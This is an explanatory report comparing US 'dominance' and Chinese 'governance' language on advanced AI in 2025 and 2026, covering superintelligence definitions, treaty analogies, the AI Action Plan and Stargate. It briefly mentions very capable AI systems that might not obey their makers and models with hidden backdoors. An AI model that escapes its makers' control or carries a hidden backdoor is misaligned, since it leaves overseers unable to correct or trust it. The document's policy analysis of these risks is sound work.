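# US dominance language and Chinese governance language on advanced AI since 2025

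## What is a bid for superintelligence, and what would make one illegitimate?

The United States and China lead the field of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2025 their governments have described it differently. American official texts use dominance language, which describes AI as a race that one country must win and then lead unchallenged. Chinese official texts use governance language, which describes AI as a shared good for countries to manage through common rules and cooperation. The contrast was plain in July 2025, when the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on the 23rd and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on the 26th.

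Neither dominance language nor governance language shows what a government thinks of building superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. A government that calls for cooperation may still want such a machine, and one that calls for victory may mean victory in chip sales. Alarm at someone else's progress is also poor evidence that a government thinks building superintelligence is wrong.

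### AGI, superintelligence and a bid

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and narrow AI as a system that performs one function at human level or better. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter by its ability to do most economic work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises this definition for leaving unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Expert surveys often ask when machines will do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. These definitions all describe AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Researchers have also tried to score progress towards AGI across ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored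 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, with high marks in mathematics and low ones in long-term memory.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) on one continuous scale. The scale is inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. AGI sits at roughly the level of the median human, ASI sits far above, and the scale ends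 in a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. No sharp line separates the levels, which is a problem for anyone who wants to outlaw ASI.

Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence" under an order that gives the term the existing legal meaning of AI (Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition). The phrase in an American document is therefore not evidence that anyone is pursuing superintelligence.

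A bid for superintelligence is a declared or evident effort by a state or company to build it. A declared bid is easy to recognise because someone with authority over the budget names superintelligence as the goal and spends accordingly. Without a declaration, an observer has to infer the bid from conduct, such as a laboratory putting most of its research into AI systems that design their own successors, and should be less confident in that conclusion.

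Spending and chip counts show what a country could attempt, but even large numbers don't establish that it is making a bid for superintelligence. A data centre full of advanced chips can run a chatbot, a weather model or a search for new drugs, and the same building could train a system meant to surpass every human expert.

A government that drifts towards superintelligence while trying to build better chatbots may be reckless, and other states may have good reason to protest, but it has not set out to build superintelligence. There is still a serious argument against drawing the line by purpose. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would be catastrophic. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks that argument into steps, one of which is that current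 techniques can reach superintelligence, because capability grows with computing power and data and no barrier stands in the way. If so, a large enough programme will get there whether or not its sponsors want it to. This bears more on danger than on intention, and a draft treaty article in the same paper covers deliberate pursuit and drift separately. Parties may not "seek to develop" artificial superintelligence (ASI). They also may not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody can be certain when further progress would produce it.

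### Three objections and two checks

A state can object to a bid for superintelligence because it opposes the goal itself, because a rival may get there first, or because the builder lacks safeguards. Only the first objection treats the bid as illegitimate, meaning wrong for anyone to attempt.

The clearest objections to the goal itself come from outside government. In late 2025 some 68,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban could eventually be lifted, but it differs from a request for better safeguards because everyone would have to stop in the meantime, including the signatories' own countries. A draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement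 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the same position in legal form. Its first article commits each party not to develop ASI or seek to develop it, so even an attempt would be a breach.

A state can object to a rival building superintelligence and still badly want to build it itself. Executive Order 14179, which President Donald Trump signed in January 2025, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). A White House fact sheet of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still gives global dominance as the aim. Both texts concern AI in general, but the same reasoning applies to superintelligence. If the bad outcome is that somebody else leads, the objector's own programme is not part of the problem, and the objection is a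 reason to speed it up.

The objection to missing safeguards is about how the work is done. When Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Proposals to license high-risk systems or create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy address the same objection. If no one can control a superintelligence, Xi's call to keep AI always under human control rules out building one. But a government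 would have to draw that conclusion itself, and a general call for control is not evidence that it has.

A state may have several reasons for objecting to a bid for superintelligence, so it helps to ask what would make it drop the objection. If it would do so once its own laboratories took the lead, its objection is to the rival. If it accepts that work may continue under rules while the safety problem remains unsolved, its objection is about safeguards. If it wants everyone to stop, itself included, it objects to the goal.

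Governments can also say this without meaning it, so two checks are useful. The first is whether the state applies its objection to itself and its friends. The second is whether it attaches a consequence, such as a law, a treaty obligation or a sanction. An export control passes the second check because it can be expensive for the countries it hits, but it fails the first because it leaves laboratories at home free to carry on. A promise of restraint with no law behind it passes the first check but fails the second.

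### What two weapons norms prohibit

A norm is a standard of right conduct that states expect of one another and of themselves. Two norms about weapons show how much it matters which act a norm condemns.

In the 1950s the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, thought tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably gain conventional status. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) tries to explain why they did not, and describes a nuclear taboo, a "de facto prohibition" against the first use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald stresses that the taboo does not entirely rule out acquiring the weapons or openly preparing to use them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) forbids most states to possess them but lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep theirs pending complete disarmament. Governments were acquiring nuclear weapons even as using them was becoming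 unacceptable, and Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, puts the world's arsenals at nearly 70,000 weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s.

The taboo does poorly on both checks. The United States and other nuclear powers resisted it for decades and voted against United Nations resolutions that called nuclear use illegal. No treaty explicitly prohibited use when Tannenwald wrote in 2005, and the World Court's 1996 opinion held use "generally" unlawful without settling the case of a state fighting for its survival. The later Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans use and possession, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, would conclude that there is no taboo, only fear of retaliation. Tannenwald's best reply is a set of cases where nuclear retaliation was impossible, such as the American war against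 Iraq in 1991. These cases are suggestive, though she concedes that it is notoriously difficult to establish why something didn't happen.

Her history shows a limit of the checks. A worldwide protest movement and states without nuclear weapons did much to create the norm against nuclear use, even though the strongest power did not want it. Applying the checks to Washington in 1955 would have correctly shown that the American government did not regard nuclear use as illegitimate, but would have missed the norm that was forming. The checks could also miss a norm forming around superintelligence.

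The nuclear taboo, however, is a poor model for rejecting a bid. A norm based on it would let states build superintelligence and condemn only certain uses, much as the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions restricts a use. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, building superintelligence causes the catastrophe, so a ban on use would come too late. The taboo also relies on what Tannenwald calls a bright line between non-use and use, and the scale from AGI to superintelligence has no line that visible.

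Biological weapons are a closer comparison. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1928, read it as a promise not to strike first, and pursued an offensive programme because the text did not forbid one, according to *Russia Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. The Biological Weapons Convention closed that gap. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and has 189 states parties, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Parties undertake never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, so a state breaks the treaty when it starts developing one, which may be years before anyone uses it.

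The Convention also passes the checks, with a large reservation about enforcement. Each party must destroy its own weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, must not help anyone else to get them, and must take the national measures needed to prevent their development on its territory. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States on 25 November 1969, before there was a treaty, and his government then rallied support for a convention based on a British proposal, according to NTI. A party can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but Cold War suspicion kept intrusive inspection out of the text, as Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains. From around 1972 the Soviet Union, a signatory, ran a secret programme called Biopreparat with some 60,000 staff; the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Boris Yeltsin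 later admitted it. An attempt to add verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A state can therefore sign a renunciation and cheat, though the fact that Moscow hid the programme instead of defending it is some evidence for the norm.

The comparison has a more serious weakness than cheating. Biological weapons are only weapons, and the Convention protects peaceful biology, including the parties' right to exchange equipment and materials for it. Superintelligence attracts governments mostly for peaceful reasons, such as medicine, science and economic growth, so an exception for peaceful purposes would defeat the rule. A state that renounced a bid would give up far more than Nixon did, and would need a stronger reason.

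The 2025 draft agreement uses the NPT as the precedent for its opening article, while acknowledging that the NPT limits an existing threat and that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. In substance, the article is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention because it exempts no group of states. The fuller draft article in the 2026 paper is closer still, because it also requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" ASI development within its borders, as the Convention does for biological weapons.

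### Events of 2025 and 2026

- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres in the United States.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American AI dominance.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President J. D. Vance presents the new administration's view of AI at a summit in Paris.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
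- 26 July 2025: China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- 24 September 2025: The chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, presents a roadmap to superintelligence.
- October 2025: Campaigners release the Statement on Superintelligence.
- November 2025: Researchers publish the draft agreement against premature superintelligence.
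- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme; Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) has the text of the order.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, the first of three meetings by November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* counts them.
- July 2026: WAICO's founding members establish it by treaty.
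- 22 September 2026: Trump tells the UN General Assembly that AI needs a new name, a speech covered in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.
- 25 September 2026: After the leaders' Washington summit, the White House announces an AI safety channel, the subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders the renaming and technology executives sign a separate accord, both reported by Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
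- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objects, according to Global Times.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 20 November 2026: Bessent describes the leaders' agreement on military AI.
- Late November 2026: Trump says the securities regulator will make his new term mandatory, in The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).
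- December 2026: The Group of 20 summit takes place in Miami, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again.

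## What did Washington say in 2025 that it wanted to win?

In 2025 the Trump administration repeatedly said that the United States was in a race for AI and had to win it. Its main texts that year were an executive order in January, a speech by Vice President J. D. Vance in February and the AI Action Plan in July. None mentions AGI or superintelligence. Officials described the prize as customers, technical standards, economic growth and military strength, but never said what event would end the race.

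### The January order and the Paris speech

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), three days after his inauguration. He had already revoked President Joe Biden's main AI order on 20 January, according to the notes to the US Code on the legal database CounselStack. Order 14179 required three White House advisers to find every agency action taken under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. It also gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

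The order states the new policy in one sentence, which gives human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the reasons for seeking dominance. It does not define dominance or provide a way to measure it, though it gave the advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the order as the foundational AI instrument of Trump's second term and describes it as a shift from managing risk to removing regulatory barriers.

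Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the transcript. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been in the title of an earlier summit. He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, stay free of ideological bias and create jobs, and that the administration would avoid excessive regulation. He also said the administration would make sure the United States builds the most powerful AI systems, with chips it designs and makes itself.

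Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and would protect leading companies, since they are often the ones asking for it. He said that when a giant firm asks for safety regulation, a government should ask who benefits. That is a fair question, but a self-interested company can still be right about a danger.

"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but he added near the end that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". He told the Europeans that America wanted partners and that trust required international rules to help AI develop. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he nevertheless refused to sign the summit's final statement.

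Vance closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones, and compared them with AI. By this reasoning, the danger of a powerful AI system depends on who owns it, so a Chinese lead is a threat and an American lead is a good thing. That view does not allow for the possibility that a system might be dangerous no matter who built it.

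Reactions to the speech depended on what listeners thought of regulation. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of European-style, risk-averse rules. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who was in Paris partly for a meeting on AI security, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that he found Vance's remarks on that subject heartening but that some other passages concerned him.

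### What the winner gets

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July, 181 days after the order. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, was the plan's main staff drafter, and it was launched at "Winning the AI Race", a Washington summit hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the *All-In* podcast. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on exporting American AI, faster permits for data centres and "woke AI" in government.

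In its launch release, the White House (2025) quoted Rubio as saying that winning was "non-negotiable" and that the plan would ensure the world "continues to run on American technology". The second phrase is a good short definition of what the administration meant by dominance, which was being the supplier whose products everyone else uses. Sacks spoke more about workers and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI".

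The three officials make the same point in the plan's introduction, where they write that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will decide the world's AI standards and gain both economically and militarily. They don't define an ecosystem, but elsewhere in the plan the American "technology stack" means hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The administration wants other countries to adopt all of it. The United States would win if more of the world built on its products than on anyone else's.

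The officials compare this with the space race, which they say America won, but the comparison doesn't fit very well. The 1969 Moon landing settled who had got there first, whereas a country with the largest AI ecosystem this year can lose that lead next year. At the front of the plan, Trump asks the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is a permanent task. The plan is also unclear about whether America already has dominance. Its introduction opens with a race to "achieve" it, and three sentences later cites the January order as a call to "retain" it.

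In its passages on capability, the plan says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", must remain the leading pioneer of breakthroughs, and should fund research into new paradigms. These goals are as consistent with ordinary industrial policy as with a bid for superintelligence. The plan also tells intelligence agencies to collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects (those working on the most advanced systems) that may affect national security.

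Other passages are evidence against a bid. The officials write that the bottleneck is slow adoption of AI, particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of good models. They also promise that AI will complement Americans' work without replacing it, and Vance had said in Paris that it "will never replace human beings". People who expected AGI within a few years would find those sentences hard to write. But politicians have reasons to reassure workers, so this is weak evidence of what anyone privately expected.

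### Three pillars and a hundred or so actions

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michele Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, puts the number of federal actions at over 90. The plan has no total, but counting the bullet points under its "Recommended Policy Actions" gives 103, with 58 under innovation, 29 under infrastructure and 16 under diplomacy and security. One of them, on building national security evaluations, appears twice in the same words. The law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the plan as nonbinding policy goals, so its effect depended largely on what agencies did next.

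The innovation pillar begins with deregulation. Agencies should find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and those that fund AI should consider how heavily a state regulates it before awarding money. The government should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It should support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because they could become global standards. Other actions cover job training, scientific datasets, automated laboratories, and the use of AI in the civil service and the armed forces. The section "Advance the Science of AI" contains only one action, which is to prioritise research that preserves America's lead in discovering new paradigms. That section would probably be longer if the government were planning a sprint towards one decisive AI system.

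The infrastructure pillar mostly concerns electricity and construction. The officials note that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has quickly built out its grid, and their slogan is "Build, Baby, Build!" They want faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres, an end to premature power station closures, and new nuclear power. They also want more electricians and ventilation technicians, and data centres secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

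The third pillar has the fewest actions, and it covers both exports to friends and restrictions on adversaries.

The full text contains very little of the vocabulary that people who worry about superintelligence use:

| Word | Times in the plan | Context |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Safety | 1 | "Safety-critical" uses of AI, in a passage on cybersecurity |
| China | 2 | Testing of Chinese models; the growth of China's grid |
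| Chinese | 4 | Influence in international bodies (a heading, printed twice); companies shaping surveillance standards; Communist Party talking points |
| Control | Nearly 30, with forms such as "controlled" | About 20 on export controls; five on controlling AI systems or their use; a few on other matters, such as access to federal data |

The zeros rule out a declared bid in this document, but they are weaker evidence about conduct, for which Stargate and the Genesis Mission are relevant. "Safety" appears only once partly because the officials discuss several of the same dangers under the word "security". The "control" row is the most revealing, because when Washington wrote about control in 2025, it usually meant keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from other countries.

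### The rival and the allies

China is clearly the rival, although the introduction never names it and refers to "competitors" and "malicious actors". Later pages mention "adversaries", "strategic rivals" and "countries of concern". American commentators were more direct. Mary Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) described a race with China for supremacy. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a White House press release of 24 July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, spoke of "a fierce competition with China".

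The plan offers the full American AI stack to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", in export packages that industry consortia would assemble. It says that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" because these countries would turn to America's rivals. The administration wants allies to copy American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling adversaries what American firms may not. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It also recommends that Washington agree on controls with groups of willing countries, so that it does not rely solely on treaty bodies.

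Under the plan, allies share in the victory as customers and enforcers, but none of its actions gives them a say in what American laboratories build.

### What the plan does about dangerous AI

The administration had a real but narrow interest in safeguards. The White House plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Its main remedy is testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. The plan also calls for CAISI to examine adversaries' models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and to compare American and foreign capabilities. Officials reason that, because America leads, the risks in its own models are a preview of what adversaries will soon possess.

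No action requires companies to submit a model before release or sets consequences for a poor test result. A government could run every listed evaluation and still have no power to stop a launch.

The officials are more candid about interpretability, research that tries to explain from the inside why a model produces a particular output. They concede that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict. They want DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a programme on interpretability, control systems and resistance to malicious inputs, and universities and agencies to hold a hackathon that probes AI systems for weaknesses. They say this is because armed forces cannot easily use unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. The plan does not mention the possibility that a very capable system might not obey its makers,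 which is why someone worried about superintelligence would want the same research.

The biosecurity section is the strictest. AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but they would still need the genetic material to make it. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen the sequences and the customers. It calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". These requirements apply to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI companies.

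These measures respond to the objection about missing safeguards, and they assume that the work will continue.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025, at a meeting South Korea had called, the UN Security Council heard the opposite case. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) has a transcript. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for coherent global regulation and a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that on current trends some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He said scientists still did not know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions, and he called for international agreements with technical means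 of verification, like those for nuclear arms.

The South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, thought that technological progress could not be reversed and proposed that countries compete for national interest while cooperating for humanity. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that the only way forward was resilience, meaning learning to use such tools and embedding them safely in society.

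Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that it would "totally reject" any effort by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, and said that America would help its partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* summarises the American position as a claim that the UN is the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies.

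Washington was happy for rules to spread internationally as long as they were American and came with American products, so the speech was not a rejection of all international rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that the July order on AI exports is meant to get American technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide. It is odd to call an ecosystem "sovereign" when it depends on another country's infrastructure, although a small state with no chip industry may reasonably prefer that to having no ecosystem.

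### The argument for dominance and the replies to it

The administration argued that AI will run through whole economies, so a country that adopts a supplier's chips and models becomes reliant on that supplier and exposed to its politics. Vance compared AI with subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and warned that partnership with authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". In the administration's view, Chinese firms will supply the world if American firms don't. It argued that heavy regulation would slow the American firms, and that global regulation would be worse because it would also give rival governments influence over the rules. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* applauded the Security Council speech for giving notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

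The worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers is reasonable, and it justifies having a good alternative, which allies could get from several competing countries. But it isn't a reason for anyone except the United States to want American dominance to be "unchallenged".

Critics object that refusing global rules leaves the world badly prepared for an accident. Axios (2025) warned that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it. The administration answers that it rejects centralised control but still works with like-minded countries, which the plan explicitly supports. That cooperation works for standards and export controls. Because it leaves out China, it works less well for an accident in a Chinese laboratory, or an American accident that affects China, when Washington would most need to talk to Beijing.

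Bengio argues that if nobody can reliably control very capable systems, the builder's nationality matters little, and winning the race could mean being first to lose control. He was asking for verifiable agreements that would bind China too, which addresses the objection that American restraint would hand Beijing the lead. The industry advocate Doug Kelly gave some support to that objection in the White House press release, where he noted that China has had a national plan for AI leadership since 2017. A complaint about UN bureaucracy does not answer Bengio's proposal. The administration already accepted that rules among several countries can work, since its own plan proposes joint export controls. It disagreed with Bengio mainly over whether loss of control is a serious possibility. Kratsios treated that possibility as ideology two months after signing a document that says frontier systems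 are poorly understood. Poor understanding does not prove that catastrophe is likely, but it is a bad basis for ruling one out.

Others thought the plan gave too much to industry. The compliance publication GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race* called it a green light for companies to move as fast as they like in the name of competition. The White House's press release does little to dispel this view, as it collects praise from Amazon, IBM, Meta and Palantir, along with trade groups for soft drinks, coal and oil workers. The White House chose these comments, so they can't show how the plan was received in general, but one includes a reservation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, praised the plan's safety testing and then asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and for strong export controls.

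There was also resistance at home to leaving AI unregulated. Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into Trump's budget law, but the Senate removed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Instead of a ban, the plan would limit some federal funding for states with burdensome rules, and it promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

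### What still held in late 2026

Dominance was still the goal in 2026. Order 14179 was still printed among the executive documents in an August 2026 copy of the US Code notes on CounselStack, and the June 2026 fact sheet quoted earlier kept global dominance as the aim. The White House's *AI Action Plan* web page opened that month with the plan's language about a race and the largest ecosystem. It listed the winner's rewards as "economic and security benefits" where the plan has "economic and military", a change that may be cosmetic.

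The Commerce Department's November 2026 limits on remote access to advanced chips tightened export restrictions by covering customers who use the chips without taking delivery of them. The limits follow the plan's aim of denying adversaries computing power.

Kratsios repeated his position on global governance at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The AI safety channel with China, announced seven months later, is consistent with that position because it is between two governments, with no international body above them. But it departs from the 2025 preference for like-minded partners. It also brought the word "safety" back into American diplomacy, nineteen months after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to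 talk about safety.

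## Are Stargate and the Genesis Mission bids for superintelligence?

The AI Action Plan does not mention superintelligence, but a government's projects can go further than its published plans, so two large American projects from 2025 are worth checking. Stargate is a private programme to build data centres for OpenAI, which wants AGI and whose chief executive has also named superintelligence as a goal. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The case that it is a bid for superintelligence is much weaker, and rests mostly on Trump's comparison of it with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

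### What Stargate's partners promised

Trump launched Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. He stood with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle (Nolan, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*, 2025). He called Stargate "the largest AI infrastructure project in history" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure*, 2025).

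*Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, would put in the first equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. The announcement gave no figure for electricity, the usual measure of a data centre's size, but by September OpenAI (2025) was describing the January promise as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". Ten gigawatts is a little less than New York City's peak demand.

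The federal government did not fund Stargate, but it gave the project a White House launch and favourable policies. In September, OpenAI credited Trump's leadership and his administration's policies with moving the work along faster than expected, without saying which policies it meant. The AI Action Plan promised faster permits and federal land for data centres, both of which would be useful to a builder. But a company that needs permits also has good reason to praise the president, however much his policies helped.

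OpenAI gave several reasons for the project in January, including American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs and a "strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies. It also said that the partners looked forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI", for the benefit of humanity, and that Stargate was a critical step toward that goal. AGI is more prominent in OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which opens by describing Stargate as a long-term effort to build the computing power needed to deliver AGI's benefits to the world. The rest of the post is mostly about customers. OpenAI argues there that more computing power produces better models, and that better models bring in more users and revenue, which pay for more computing power.

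### Who is paying

Stargate, the new company that Trump introduced, may never have amounted to much. In mid-2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that it was "not yet formed", according to The Decoder. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* cites three people involved in the project, who told The Information, a technology news outlet, that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres more than a year after the launch. They said the partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses. All three companies declined to comment.

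OpenAI went back to its partners one at a time. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts, in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. The Decoder reports that the two companies share the cost of delays and overruns. For a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI took a long lease and control of the design, while SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, would develop and own the project. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

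"Stargate" has therefore become a name for OpenAI's whole data-centre programme. Private companies fund it, and Oracle and SoftBank are counting on OpenAI to earn enough to pay its bills. The programme is a large commercial bet by several firms, and much less centralised than the White House launch suggested.

### What Stargate had built by late 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI announced five more Stargate sites and put total planned investment at over $400 billion within three years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by a research group that tracks AI's growth, found construction or land clearing at seven American sites in April 2026, with only Abilene operating.

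| Site | Planned power, including cooling | Developer | Epoch AI's expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Vantage | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | STACK | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Vantage | End of 2028 |
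| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Related Digital | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank and Foxconn | Unknown |

OpenAI said that same month that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts. This must refer to signed contracts, since Epoch AI put working capacity at about 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI had also dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site.

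On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight were running by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts. It bases the estimate for the last two on satellite pictures and the pace of earlier construction. These figures exclude cooling, so they are lower than the 1.2 gigawatts in the table. Epoch AI puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. That is about 6 per cent of the promised $500 billion, nearly two years into a four-year plan, although the partners have also spent money at other sites.

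In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed Abilene only third among the country's AI data centres, behind an Amazon site that serves Anthropic and behind Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI.

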